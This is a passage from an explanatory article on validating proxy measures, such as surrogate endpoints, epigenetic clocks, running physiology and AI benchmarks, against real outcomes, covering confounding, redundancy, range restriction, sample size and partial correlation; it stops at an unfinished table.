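# Validating proxy measures against outcomes: confounding, redundant proxies and control conditions

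## What a proxy measure is and what can make it look valid

A proxy measure stands in for something that is harder, slower or more expensive to observe. Physicians track blood pressure because heart attacks are rare and take years to occur. Coaches compute training-load ratios to anticipate injuries, and AI developers report scores on fixed sets of test questions (benchmarks) because they can't observe a system on every task it might perform. The practice is mostly sensible. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, listed the usual reasons for using proxies in medicine. A frequent or early event allows a smaller or shorter trial than a rare or late one, and measuring the outcome itself may be invasive, uncomfortable or expensive.

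Validating a proxy means showing that it can stand in for the outcome of interest. Researchers typically measure the proxy and an accepted outcome on the same people or systems and report that the two are correlated. Such correlations are easy to find, and the researchers' explanation is only one of several that fit.

### The vocabulary

Validation studies share a small set of terms. The examples beside each one are illustrations, not findings.

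| Term | Meaning | Medicine | Sport | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A measure that replaces a quantity harder, slower or costlier to observe | Blood pressure | A player's training load this week relative to the usual load | Share of olympiad maths problems a model solves |
| Target | The quantity or ability the proxy stands for | Risk of heart disease | Risk of injury | Mathematical reasoning |
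| Standard outcome | The accepted measure against which researchers check the proxy | Heart attacks during ten years of follow-up | Injuries in the club doctor's log | Mathematicians' grades for the model's work on new problems |
| Correlation | How closely two measures move together, from −1 to 1 | Patients with higher pressure have more heart attacks | Players with higher ratios appear more often in the log | Models with higher scores earn better grades |
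| Reliability | The share of a measure's variance that is not measurement error, from 0 to 1 | Two readings ten minutes apart agree | Two tracking devices on one player agree | Two runs of the same model give the same score |
| Validity | How well the evidence supports reading the proxy as the target | Whether lower pressure means lower risk | Whether a high ratio means a likelier injury | Whether a high score means better reasoning in general |

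The correlation coefficient, r, is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Its square is the share of the variance in one measure that is accounted for by predicting it from the other with a straight line.

Reliability limits how strongly two measures can be expected to correlate. If their errors are unrelated, the expected correlation is the correlation between the error-free quantities times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, a proxy with reliability .7 and an outcome with reliability .8 will correlate at about .75 even if both track exactly the same thing, so a moderate correlation may only reflect measurement error. Measurement error can also make a measure look more useful than it is. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) showed that ignoring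 this error often leads researchers to conclude that a measure adds information when it adds none.

A perfectly reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, therefore defines two kinds of validation. Analytical validation establishes a test's technical performance, such as its accuracy and precision, but not its usefulness. Clinical validation establishes whether the test acceptably identifies, measures or predicts the thing of interest.

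The outcome used to validate a proxy may also be a poor measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) imagines a psychologist who checks whether counting dots on a drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity" by comparing it with a psychiatrist's rating. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, and the deciding evidence is that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good, or as poor, a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. Sometimes the proxy even replaces the outcome. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly matched their own sense of hot and cold. But observers agreed more about the mercury than about what they felt, and melting points were more consistent when measured with it, so people stopped using the sense of touch as the criterion.

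Philosophers disagree about whether validity is a property of the instrument or of the inference someone draws from its score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adopts the second account for AI benchmarks but treats the two as compatible. Its example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Under ordinary sampling assumptions, a model's score estimates how often it will err on further images of the same kind. Researchers also use ImageNet as a proxy for progress in image classification as a whole, which requires assumptions that sampling theory does not supply.

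The inference-based account is probably more useful for judging a study, because a score that is good evidence for a modest claim can be poor evidence for a more ambitious one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. We can reasonably infer that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Inferring that it reasons like a human expert is much harder to justify, because human reasoning also draws on common sense and adaptability, which olympiad scores reveal little about.

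### Four explanations for the same correlation

Suppose a proxy and a standard outcome correlate at .64. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two things correlate, either one causes the other or they have a common cause, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, the principle does not appear to hold universally. For proxies, it helps to divide the possibilities a little differently and to add correlations produced by the arithmetic or the sampling. These possibilities are easy to compare in a causal diagram, which shows the variables with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

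Researchers hope that a proxy correlates with the standard outcome because both reflect the target. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from the target to the proxy and another from the target to the outcome. If the target correlates .8 with each of them, the relationships are linear and nothing else connects the two, then proxy and outcome correlate at .8 × .8 = .64. In medicine, the proxy often lies on the route to the outcome instead, as when high blood pressure damages the heart, so the arrows form a chain.

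The correlation would still be .64 if the variable at the top were not the target but a confounder, some other variable that influences both the proxy and the outcome. The correlation alone therefore can't show which variable belongs there. Cronbach and Meehl give a made-up example of a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures academic ambition, and only other evidence can decide between them. If it measures ambition, it should give different results when the threat is economic. Ambition would also start to look like a poor explanation if the test's scores had almost no correlation with vocational aims or social class.

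National wealth is a confounder in the relationship between television ownership and life expectancy. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, point out that countries with more televisions per household have longer life expectancies, and that both follow gross national product per capita. In a causal diagram, arrows run from national wealth to television ownership and to life expectancy, with no arrow between those two. Rossman (1994), in *Televisions, Physicians, and Life Expectancy*, compiled data for a statistics class on the 40 countries that had more than 20 million people in 1990. Life expectancy correlated at −.606 with the number of people per television, so it tended to be higher where televisions were more common. Rossman asked his students whether shipping televisions to countries with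 short life expectancies would make the inhabitants live longer, and most of them found the question laughable.

Rossman's data also show that a proxy's predictive strength is no guide to whether it has any causal connection to the target. The data included the number of people per physician, which seems a much more plausible proxy for a nation's health than televisions, and most students preferred it. Its raw correlation with life expectancy was slightly stronger, at −.666. But neither relationship was linear, and after he took logarithms to straighten them, televisions accounted for 73.1% of the variation in life expectancy and physicians for 69.3%.

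The third possibility is that the proxy repeats a measure already in use. The target has arrows to the older measure and to the outcome, while the new proxy has an arrow from the older measure or from whatever that measure picks up. If the new proxy correlates .8 with the older measure, the older measure correlates .8 with the outcome, and the new proxy is related to the outcome only through the older measure, the new proxy's correlation with the outcome is again .64.

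Psychology's standard case is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. R. L. Thorndike examined it in 1936, and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) reanalysed it. Three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, recognition of mental states) correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but recognition of mental states correlated at .47 with a vocabulary test, and sense of humour at .48 with a comprehension test. If social intelligence were a separate ability, the subtests should have correlated more strongly with each other than with ordinary tests of mental alertness. There was therefore little reason to attribute whatever the test predicted to a new ability.

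Finally, the correlation may come from how an analyst calculated the measures or chose the sample. Suppose the analyst compares distance run per minute played with injuries per minute played. Both figures are divided by minutes played, so an error in the minutes pushes both the same way. Similarly, if one shared component accounts for 64% of the variance in each of two sums, the sums will correlate at .64 even if their other components are unrelated.

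A shared method of measurement can make a proxy look valid in much the same way. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of the correlation between the ratings seems to have come from the rating method, with one general impression of a classmate influencing every rating. The AI equivalent would be a proxy and an outcome that both depend on grades from the same automated judge.

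A proxy and an outcome can also correlate because both affect who is included in the study. Suppose a football club signs only players who are fast or skilful. The slow players it signs must be skilful, so speed and skill correlate negatively at the club even if they are unrelated in the population. Selection can also shrink a real correlation. Teaching slides from the Personality Project, a psychology website, mention that restriction of range lowers the measured validity of the SAT, the American college admissions test. When most of the low scorers are missing, scores vary less and so correlate less strongly with the outcome.

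### Confounding and redundancy

A confounded proxy is easy to confuse with a redundant one because statistical software gives much the same result for both. If national wealth fully explains the link between televisions and life expectancy, televisions no longer help predict life expectancy once wealth is in the model. A redundant new test also stops helping once the older test is in the model. In the invented figures above, the partial correlation (what remains between two variables after removing what a third predicts) is zero in both cases.

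Confounded and redundant proxies differ in how they are connected to the target. The number of television sets in a country may carry no information of its own about health. It tracks wealth, which does affect health, so it would mislead if a country grew rich without buying televisions, or if a charity shipped televisions to a poor one. A redundant proxy does carry information about the target, but it repeats what an existing measure already provides, like a second thermometer on the same wall. It can be well worth having if it is cheaper or quicker than the existing measure, but it should not be counted as independent evidence.

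Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible, with a continuum in between. So when a new questionnaire agrees with an old one that asks nearly the same questions, this is evidence of reliability but only weak evidence of validity. Cronbach and Meehl set a strict condition for substituting the new questionnaire for the old one. The two must correlate so highly that hardly any of the reliable variance in either is independent of the other.

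Whether a proxy is confounded or redundant can depend on the claim it is used to support. Cancer researchers often study a mechanism in animals or cell cultures, derive a gene expression signature from it (a set of genes whose activity they combine into a score), and conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer because the score correlates with patients' survival. Venet and colleagues found that most of this correlation in breast cancer is due to proliferation (how many of the tumour's cells are dividing), and that even signatures of randomly chosen genes usually predict survival. If the claim is that stem cells drive the disease, for example, proliferation is a confounder. For a doctor who only wants a prognosis, the same signature is closer to redundant, because doctors have used proliferation to predict the course of breast cancer for decades. A developer who announces a benchmark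 for planning ability would need to check both whether larger models score higher for reasons unrelated to planning and whether the scores differ much from those on tests already in common use.

### Where the tests come from

Many of the methods for telling these explanations apart come from psychology, where researchers usually can't observe what they want to measure directly. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it, and the term "construct validity" came out of that work. Cronbach and Meehl explained the idea in full in 1955. A construct is an attribute that psychologists assume people have and assume is reflected in test performance. They argued that when no available outcome fully captures a construct, investigators must gather many kinds of evidence and ask which constructs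 account for the differences in scores.

Four years later, Campbell and Fiske turned part of that into a procedure in which researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait should correlate across methods (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity). The second requirement was less familiar, since it means a correlation can be too high. Campbell and Fiske quote the committee's remark that a low correlation with athletic ability may be as encouraging as a high one with reading comprehension.

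Lee Sechrest added incremental validity in 1963. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) reports his view that a test for practical use must improve on predictions from easily obtained information, not just on chance. That information included at least a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and preferably also simpler and cheaper tests.

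In medicine, the problem arose with surrogate endpoints, the markers that trials use in place of how patients feel, function or survive. Under definitions used in the late 1980s, a surrogate mainly needed to correlate well with the true endpoint, and usually to have a biological rationale. Prentice proposed a stricter definition and turned it into formal criteria. Under his definition, a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. A marker is therefore a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may stand in for coronary heart disease in a trial comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but Prentice thought it unlikely to do so in a trial comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

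## Stating the claim and choosing the outcome and the sample

Prentice defined a surrogate relative to particular treatments, and the evidence needed to validate any proxy similarly depends on its intended use. Three claims are common, and researchers can easily collect evidence for one and then report another.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the proxy predicts the outcome in this population | Accurate predictions for new cases from the same population | Predictions for new cases that are no better than guessing the average |
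| Measurement: the proxy measures the named ability | Strong correlations with different measures of that ability, weaker ones with measures of other abilities, and scores that fall when the ability is missing | Scores that follow some other ability just as closely, or stay high when the task no longer needs the ability |
| Replacement: the proxy can replace the outcome when people compare treatments or system versions | A series of comparisons in which differences on the proxy match differences on the outcome | A treatment or new version that improves the proxy and leaves the outcome unchanged or worse |

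Suppose a software company finds that AI models with higher scores on a coding benchmark also fix more of its customers' bugs. This correlation supports a prediction claim about similar models and similar bugs, even if the company doesn't know why the correlation holds. If the benchmark's developer advertises the score as a measure of software engineering ability, the correlation isn't enough, since models might do well on both because they have memorised a lot of public code. It also isn't enough if the company uses the score as a replacement, in place of counting bug fixes, to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. The company then needs to know that whatever raised the score also raised the number of bugs fixed. Training on problems that resemble the benchmark could raise the score alone, even if scores and bug fixes had correlated perfectly among earlier models. Drug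 regulators face the same problem with surrogate endpoints.

Success on one claim doesn't guarantee success on another. An excellent test of coding ability might predict bug fixes poorly if most bug reports are too vague for anyone to act on.

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about constructs from claims about criteria, which are directly observable. They also point out that a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim, so it is sometimes right to respond to a failed validation by narrowing the claim rather than building another test.

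Many benchmark developers skip this work. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers were fairly generous and accepted authors' suggestions that a design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting.

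### Epigenetic clocks and the wrong standard outcome

Ageing research provides a well-studied example of a standard outcome that can spoil a validation. Small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA at particular sites, and the proportion of cells with a tag at a given site changes with age. An epigenetic clock is a formula that estimates a person's age from these proportions. The two best-known early clocks are Hannum's (71 sites) and Horvath's (353 sites), both from 2013. Their developers chose the sites and weights that best predicted calendar age.

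Researchers can find out a person's calendar age without a blood test, so they use the clock's errors to try to estimate biological age, which is roughly how far the person's body has deteriorated. They regress predicted age on calendar age and keep the residual, the difference between a person's predicted age and the regression line's value for their calendar age. People with positive residuals are supposed to be ageing faster than their peers.

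Calendar age is exact and everyone has one, but using it as the standard outcome can make a clock's residual less useful for predicting death. If the clock's predictions equalled calendar age exactly, the residual would be zero for everyone and couldn't predict who will die. The standard deviation of the residual is the standard deviation of predicted age times √(1 − r²), where r is the clock's correlation with calendar age. If predicted ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 6.5 years at r = .90 and about 2.1 years at r = .99. Some of the lost variation is measurement noise, but the rest may be the differences in health that the researchers were looking for, and validating against calendar age rewards the developer for removing both.

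Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues* (2019). They assembled 13,661 blood and saliva samples from 14 cohorts and built clocks from training sets of different sizes. They then tested whether the residuals predicted death in two groups of older Scots, born in 1921 and 1936, whose samples they had left out of the training data. Larger training sets gave more accurate clocks, and the best had a typical error of about two years. As accuracy improved, the statistical evidence that the residuals predicted death got weaker.

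The table gives their hazard ratios with 95% confidence intervals. A hazard ratio of 1.12 means that a person whose residual is five years higher has a 12% higher death rate at any given time. The two new clocks come from the largest training sets and differ in their statistical method. Elastic net selects a few hundred sites, while best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP) gives some weight to every site.

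| Clock | Born 1921 (386 deaths) | Born 1936 (214 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Hannum | 1.12 (1.02–1.23) | 1.18 (1.02–1.37) |
| Horvath | 1.09 (1.00–1.20) | 1.19 (1.06–1.32) |
| New clock, elastic net | 1.08 (0.91–1.27) | 1.00 (0.79–1.28) |
| New clock, BLUP | 1.20 (0.99–1.46) | 1.25 (0.95–1.64) |

The elastic net results fit the argument well, particularly in the younger cohort. The BLUP results fit less well, because their hazard ratios are larger than the older clocks', though less certain. They are larger partly because the ratios are given per five years, which in these cohorts is less than one standard deviation on Hannum's clock but more than one and a half on the BLUP clock. Per standard deviation, the BLUP ratios are about 1.13 in both cohorts, compared with roughly 1.15 and 1.21 for Hannum's. So the signal probably weakened, but the study doesn't establish that it disappeared, and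 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too little data to detect it.

They also found that the mix of white blood cells in a sample was a confounder, because it affects methylation and is related to mortality. After they adjusted for measured cell counts, only Horvath's clock in the younger cohort was still associated with death at the conventional significance level, and that association was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The less accurate clocks may therefore have predicted death partly because they reflected blood composition.

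Later developers built clocks to predict other outcomes, such as mortality (GrimAge) and how quickly several organ systems deteriorate in people of the same age (DunedinPACE). *An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks* (Mavrommatis, Belsky and colleagues, 2025) tested old and new clocks on 18,859 Scottish volunteers, using ten years of records on 174 diseases. After adjustment for smoking, weight, deprivation and other risk factors, 176 associations between a clock and a disease were significant. The seven clocks fitted to calendar age accounted for only 9. The six fitted to mortality, health or the pace of ageing accounted for 162, and an estimate of the length of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, accounted for the other 5.

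Two smaller studies from March 2026 had similar results. *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* (Kuo, Moore and colleagues, 2026) followed 699 Italian adults for up to 24 years, during which 396 died. The hazard ratio for death per standard deviation at the start of the study was 1.06 for Horvath's clock, 1.12 for Hannum's and 1.38 for GrimAge, and the interval for Horvath's included 1. In Berlin, *Comparing fourteen consensus biomarkers of aging* (Vetter, Junge and colleagues, 2026) found that DunedinPACE and GrimAge were the only clocks still associated with death after adjustment for age, sex, lifestyle and ancestry.

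Clocks based on blood proteins have the same problem as those based on methylation. *Aptamer-Based Platforms for Human Aging Biomarkers*, a review of protein clocks, points out that a correlation of .94 with calendar age shows how well the model reproduces its training target, not that it measures biological ageing. Similarly, if someone adjusts a new AI benchmark until it reproduces the rankings from an old one, a perfect match would mean that the new benchmark added nothing.

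Using a better outcome made the clocks better predictors, but it didn't show what they measure. GrimAge contains a methylation-based estimate of smoking, which may explain much of its association with lung disease. Even for predicting death, it adds little to ordinary risk factors. Mavrommatis and colleagues report that adding the second version of GrimAge to age, sex, smoking and the other risk factors raised the area under the curve from .851 to .865. The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who died than to a randomly chosen person who survived.

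Replacing the outcome with a proxy would require even more evidence. *Biological aging for the advancement of biogerontology*, a review of the field, says an ageing biomarker should respond to changes in the underlying process. Kuo and colleagues found that people whose ageing clocks sped up were more likely to die, given their starting values. But declining health could cause both the speeding up and the deaths, so a drug that slowed the clock would not necessarily lengthen life.

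### Range restriction and elite runners

Vetter and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated the true associations because their participants were healthier than the general population. Range restriction can shrink a correlation even if the relationship between proxy and outcome hasn't changed, and a formula gives the size of the effect. The same problem lowers the measured validity of the SAT.

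If r is the correlation in the full population and u is the proxy's standard deviation in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population, the expected correlation in the sample is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

To see where the formula comes from, suppose both measures have a standard deviation of 1 in the full population. The straight line that predicts the outcome from the proxy then accounts for r² of the outcome's variance and leaves 1 − r² as scatter. In a selected sample whose proxy scores have a standard deviation of u, the line accounts for r²u² and the scatter stays at 1 − r². The correlation in that sample, r′, is the square root of the line's share of the new total. With r = .80 and u = .3, the correlation falls to about .37, and the share of variance the proxy accounts for falls from 64% to 14%. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear, that the scatter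 is equal throughout the range and that the sample was selected on the proxy itself.

Maximal oxygen uptake, the largest amount of oxygen a person can use per minute, is a common proxy for endurance. Among the 18 male distance runners in *Plasma lactate accumulation and distance running performance* (1979), it correlated at .83 or more with performance over distances from 3.2 km to the marathon. Conley and Krahenbuhl (1980) studied highly trained runners of comparable ability, who averaged 32.1 minutes for 10 km and had similar uptakes, with a mean of 71.7 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. In this group, the correlation between uptake and race time was −.12.

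Running economy, the amount of oxygen a runner uses at a given speed, separated the faster of these runners from the slower. It correlated with race time at .79 to .83, depending on the speed, and accounted for about 65% of the variation in times. Economy could predict race time because it still varied among these runners. *Echinacea supplementation*, a review of a herbal supplement's effects on fitness, cites a study that sorted runners into four groups, from untrained to elite, and found a gap of about 20% between the most and least economical runners in every group.

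The weak correlation has another possible explanation besides range restriction. Elvish, Trowell and colleagues (2026), in *Biological and Race Strategy Characteristics Investigated in Elite Endurance Track Running*, note that higher uptake consistently goes with better performance among trained runners, whereas several studies of faster runners find no association. They suggest that elite runners need a minimum uptake, beyond which more doesn't help. If they are right, the relationship itself changes among elite runners, and no correction for range restriction will recover it.

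When researchers select a sample on the proxy, they can distinguish the two explanations by comparing slopes. Restriction lowers the correlation but leaves the slope unchanged, while a threshold flattens the slope. However, coaches and race organisers select runners on performance, which also flattens the slope. Among runners with nearly equal race times, anyone with a lower uptake must be making up for it somewhere else, probably with better economy. Uptake does vary among good runners; in *The Correlation between Running Economy and Maximal Oxygen Uptake* (Shaw, Ingham and colleagues, 2015), the 98 trained men averaged 73.0 with a standard deviation of 6.3. A coach choosing among elite runners can therefore conclude that uptake won't help much with the choice, but not that it is irrelevant to running fast.

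### Pooling weak and strong AI models

A sample that is too varied can make a proxy look better than it is. An evaluator who wants a large sample of AI models may include small, old ones that nobody would now consider buying. Suppose half the models are weak and half are strong, and that within each group the benchmark has no correlation with success in real work. If the group averages are four within-group standard deviations apart on both measures, the correlation across all the models is .80. The benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, which the buyer could already do, but it doesn't help the buyer choose among the strong ones. Newer models also tend to score higher on almost everything, so a sample that spans several years will usually produce a high correlation.

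Scores on a benchmark can also get too close to the maximum to compare methods reliably. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. When every candidate scores that high, the remaining differences are tiny, and noise may account for much of them.

It helps to report both the correlation for the full set of models and the correlation among the models that someone would actually compare. Prediction error in the units of the outcome is often more informative than either. In the earlier example, with r = .80 and u = .3, the typical prediction error is 0.6 of the outcome's original standard deviation both before and after restriction. Guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 1 in the same units in the full population, where the proxy is a large improvement, but only 0.65 in the restricted sample,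 where the proxy barely helps.

The choice of test questions can also limit what a score predicts. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on them wouldn't predict performance on the same problems with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. In their review, 27.0% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using questions because they are readily available.

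### How many independent cases there are

The precision of a correlation between benchmark scores and real results depends mainly on the number of models. There may be only a dozen, even if the benchmark has 10,000 questions and can score each model precisely. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly and the questions are independent, the standard error of its score is 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 questions and 4 points with 100.

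The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation r uses R. A. Fisher's transformation. The analyst converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent cases, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the two ends back to correlations. For r = .80 and 12 models, z is 1.10 and the standard error is 1/3. The interval runs from about .42 to .94, so the proxy might account for less than a fifth of the variance in the outcome or for nearly nine-tenths. With the same r and 50 models, the interval would run from .67 to .88.

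Weak correlations are just as uncertain. Conley and Krahenbuhl's p value of .35 for oxygen uptake implies about 12 runners if the test was one-sided. With that many runners, the interval around the correlation of −.12 extends from roughly −.65 to .49, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or a useful one.

In survival studies, the precision of an estimate depends more on the number of deaths than on the number of people. Zhang and colleagues' 1936 cohort had 906 members and their 1921 cohort had 436, yet the interval for the elastic net clock is wider in the larger cohort, where fewer people had died. Vetter and colleagues had methylation data on 1,083 people, but only 90 of them had died, so the lack of a significant result for some clocks is weak evidence that those clocks don't predict mortality.

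These calculations assume independent cases. AI evaluators can easily enlarge a sample by running one base model with several prompts, reasoning budgets or rounds of extra training, but these settings all share the base model's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the 12 "models" are really three base models with four settings each. If the settings made no difference, there would be only three cases, n − 3 would be zero, and Fisher's method would give no interval. If settings of one base model resemble each other with an intraclass correlation of .9 on both measures, a common approximation puts the effective number of cases at 12/(1 + 3 × .9 × .9), or about 3.5, which is hardly better than three.

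The simplest remedy is to keep one setting per base model and choose it in advance. The alternative is to include the dependence in the statistical model. Mavrommatis and colleagues had to do this because their volunteers had recruited relatives. They added a matrix that recorded how closely each pair of participants was related. Sometimes the information needed for either remedy is missing. Elvish and colleagues could not always remove repeated measurements of the same athlete from their review, because many studies didn't name the athletes.

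### What to fix before looking at the data

Analysts who choose the outcome, the sample or the definitions after seeing the results can usually find a version in which the proxy works, and their choices often look harmless. Vetter and colleagues counted people as frail if they met at least one of five criteria, and frailty was not associated with death in their fully adjusted analysis. When they required three criteria in a later wave of the study, the associations were substantially stronger. Both definitions are defensible, so the safeguard is to name the main one in advance and report the other as a check.

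The population needs an equally explicit rule. Elvish and colleagues complain that sports scientists use "elite" for anyone from regional competitors to Olympic medallists. In their own review, one way for a group to qualify was for its average to meet an Olympic or World Championship entry standard, which was 28 minutes for the men's 10,000 metres. Conley and Krahenbuhl's "elite cluster of finishers" averaged more than four minutes slower than that. Someone evaluating AI models could write a similar rule, for example to include every model released in the past year below a certain price, with one setting for each base model.

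The number of comparisons matters too. With 14 clocks and 174 diseases, Mavrommatis and colleagues tested 2,436 associations. At the conventional threshold of .05, about 120 would look significant even if no clock predicted anything. They divided the threshold by the number of diseases, which cut the expected number of false positives to less than one across all 14 clocks. In AI evaluation, Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most had no significance threshold to correct.

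A plan should also state what result would count as failure. For a buyer, this might be a correlation below .5 among the shortlisted models, or a prediction error too large to tell them apart. With 12 models, an observed correlation of .80 would not rule out a true value below .5, so calculating the confidence interval beforehand can show that a study is too small to be worth running.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a four-step procedure from educational and psychological testing. Researchers define the inference they want to draw, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence. They then repeat the procedure for the narrower inference. Repeating it matters most when the data suggested the narrowing. For example, if an analyst finds that a benchmark predicts real results only for large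 models, or only for one kind of task, that is a new prediction claim and needs to be tested on models that were not used to find it.

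## Finding confounders and adjusting for them

Anyone who claims that a proxy measures an ability, or that it can replace the outcome, needs to show that a confounder didn't produce the correlation. That means listing the variables that could influence both the proxy and the outcome, drawing a causal diagram, deciding which variables to adjust for, adjusting for them and testing the adjustment.

### Choosing the variables

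Suppose that in a primary school, the children with bigger feet read better. Nobody would treat shoe size as a measure of reading ability, because children's feet grow and their reading improves as they get older. In general, a researcher has to use knowledge of the subject to list possible confounders, including variables that nobody recorded. The researcher then draws an arrow from each variable to the proxy if it influences the proxy, and to the outcome if it influences the outcome. Age has arrows to both shoe size and reading, so the researcher should adjust for it. Family income might be another confounder, if richer children eat better and also own more books.

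Some researchers rule out a variable as a confounder because it has no significant association with the outcome. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (2024) quotes published examples, including a study of drug resistance whose authors dismissed most of the differences between patients in different countries for this reason. The argument is weak because a small study can easily miss a real association.

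*Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* warns that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the effect of interest may introduce bias as easily as remove it. Psychologists who study metacognition (how well people judge their own performance) often adjust for how well people did the task itself.

It is a mistake to adjust for a variable on the causal path from the proxy to the outcome. High blood pressure damages arteries, and damaged arteries cause heart attacks. If a researcher compares only patients whose arteries are equally damaged, blood pressure will look much less dangerous than it is, because the comparison leaves out the harm it does by damaging arteries. The researcher can't detect this mistake from the correlations alone, because arterial damage correlates with both blood pressure and heart attacks, as a confounder would, and adjusting for it shrinks their correlation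 in the same way. The researcher has to know what causes what. This can be hard to determine, for example when an AI model's size might be either a confounder or a cause of the ability that a benchmark targets.

Adjusting for a common effect of the proxy and the outcome can create a false correlation between them. Suppose training load and injury are otherwise unrelated, but both increase the number of matches a player misses, because coaches rest players who have trained hard and injured players can't play. Among players who missed five matches, those who trained lightly probably missed them through injury, while some of those who trained hard were resting. An analyst who adjusts for missed matches would therefore conclude that hard training prevents injuries. Selecting on a common effect can also create a false correlation, as it did at the football club that signed only fast or skilful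 players.

### Partial correlation

The simplest adjustment is the partial correlation. The researcher predicts shoe size from age, predicts reading scores from age, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. If x is the proxy, y the outcome and z the confounder, the result is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

The formula can be derived by rescaling all three variables to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best straight-line prediction of x from z is then r(xz) times z, and the best prediction of y is r(yz) times z. The errors in these two predictions have covariance r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz) and variances 1 − r(xz)² and 1 − r(yz)². Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation between the errors, which is the formula.

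Suppose that in a school of 100 children, shoe size correlates with reading at .60, age with shoe size at .80 and age with reading at .75. The numerator of the partial correlation between shoe size and reading, controlling for age, is .60 − .80 × .75 = 0, so shoe size is uncorrelated with reading among children of the same age.

The partial correlation formula gives a number whether or not the adjustment makes sense. If training load and injury are uncorrelated, and each correlates at .60 with missed matches, adjusting for missed matches gives a partial correlation between load and injury of −.36/.64, or about −.56.

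When there are several confounders, researchers usually put them all in a multiple regression. Both methods assume straight-line relationships unless the researcher adds curves. If reading improves quickly at first and then levels off, adjusting for age with a straight line won't remove all of age's influence. Comparing only children of nearly the same age avoids this problem, but it discards most of the possible comparisons.

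### Confounders measured with error

Now suppose the school has lost the birth dates and a teacher guesses each child's age, with a reliability of .70. Random errors in the guesses reduce both of age's correlations by a factor of √.70, from .80 to about .67 and from .75 to about .63. Their product falls from .60 to .42, so the adjustment removes too little and leaves a partial correlation of about .31. Children with the same guessed age still differ in real age, and the older ones have bigger feet and read better. With 100 children, the partial correlation is significant (p is about .002) and its 95% confidence interval runs from about .12 to .48, although the true value is zero. Testing 10,000 children wouldn't help, because a larger sample would only narrow the interval around .31.

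Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a similar problem with 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at .49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced this to −.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40, only reduced it to .33. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, they still found a spurious relationship after adjusting for the ratings.

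They also calculated how often such false positives should occur in studies of different sizes. In the table, the predictor has no relationship with the outcome once the true confounder is held constant, so a correct test at the .05 level would be significant 5% of the time. The second column gives the confounder's correlation with both the predictor and the outcome. The reliabilities apply to both the predictor and the confounder.

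| Sample size | Correlation with the confounder | False positives at reliability .40 | False positives at reliability .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
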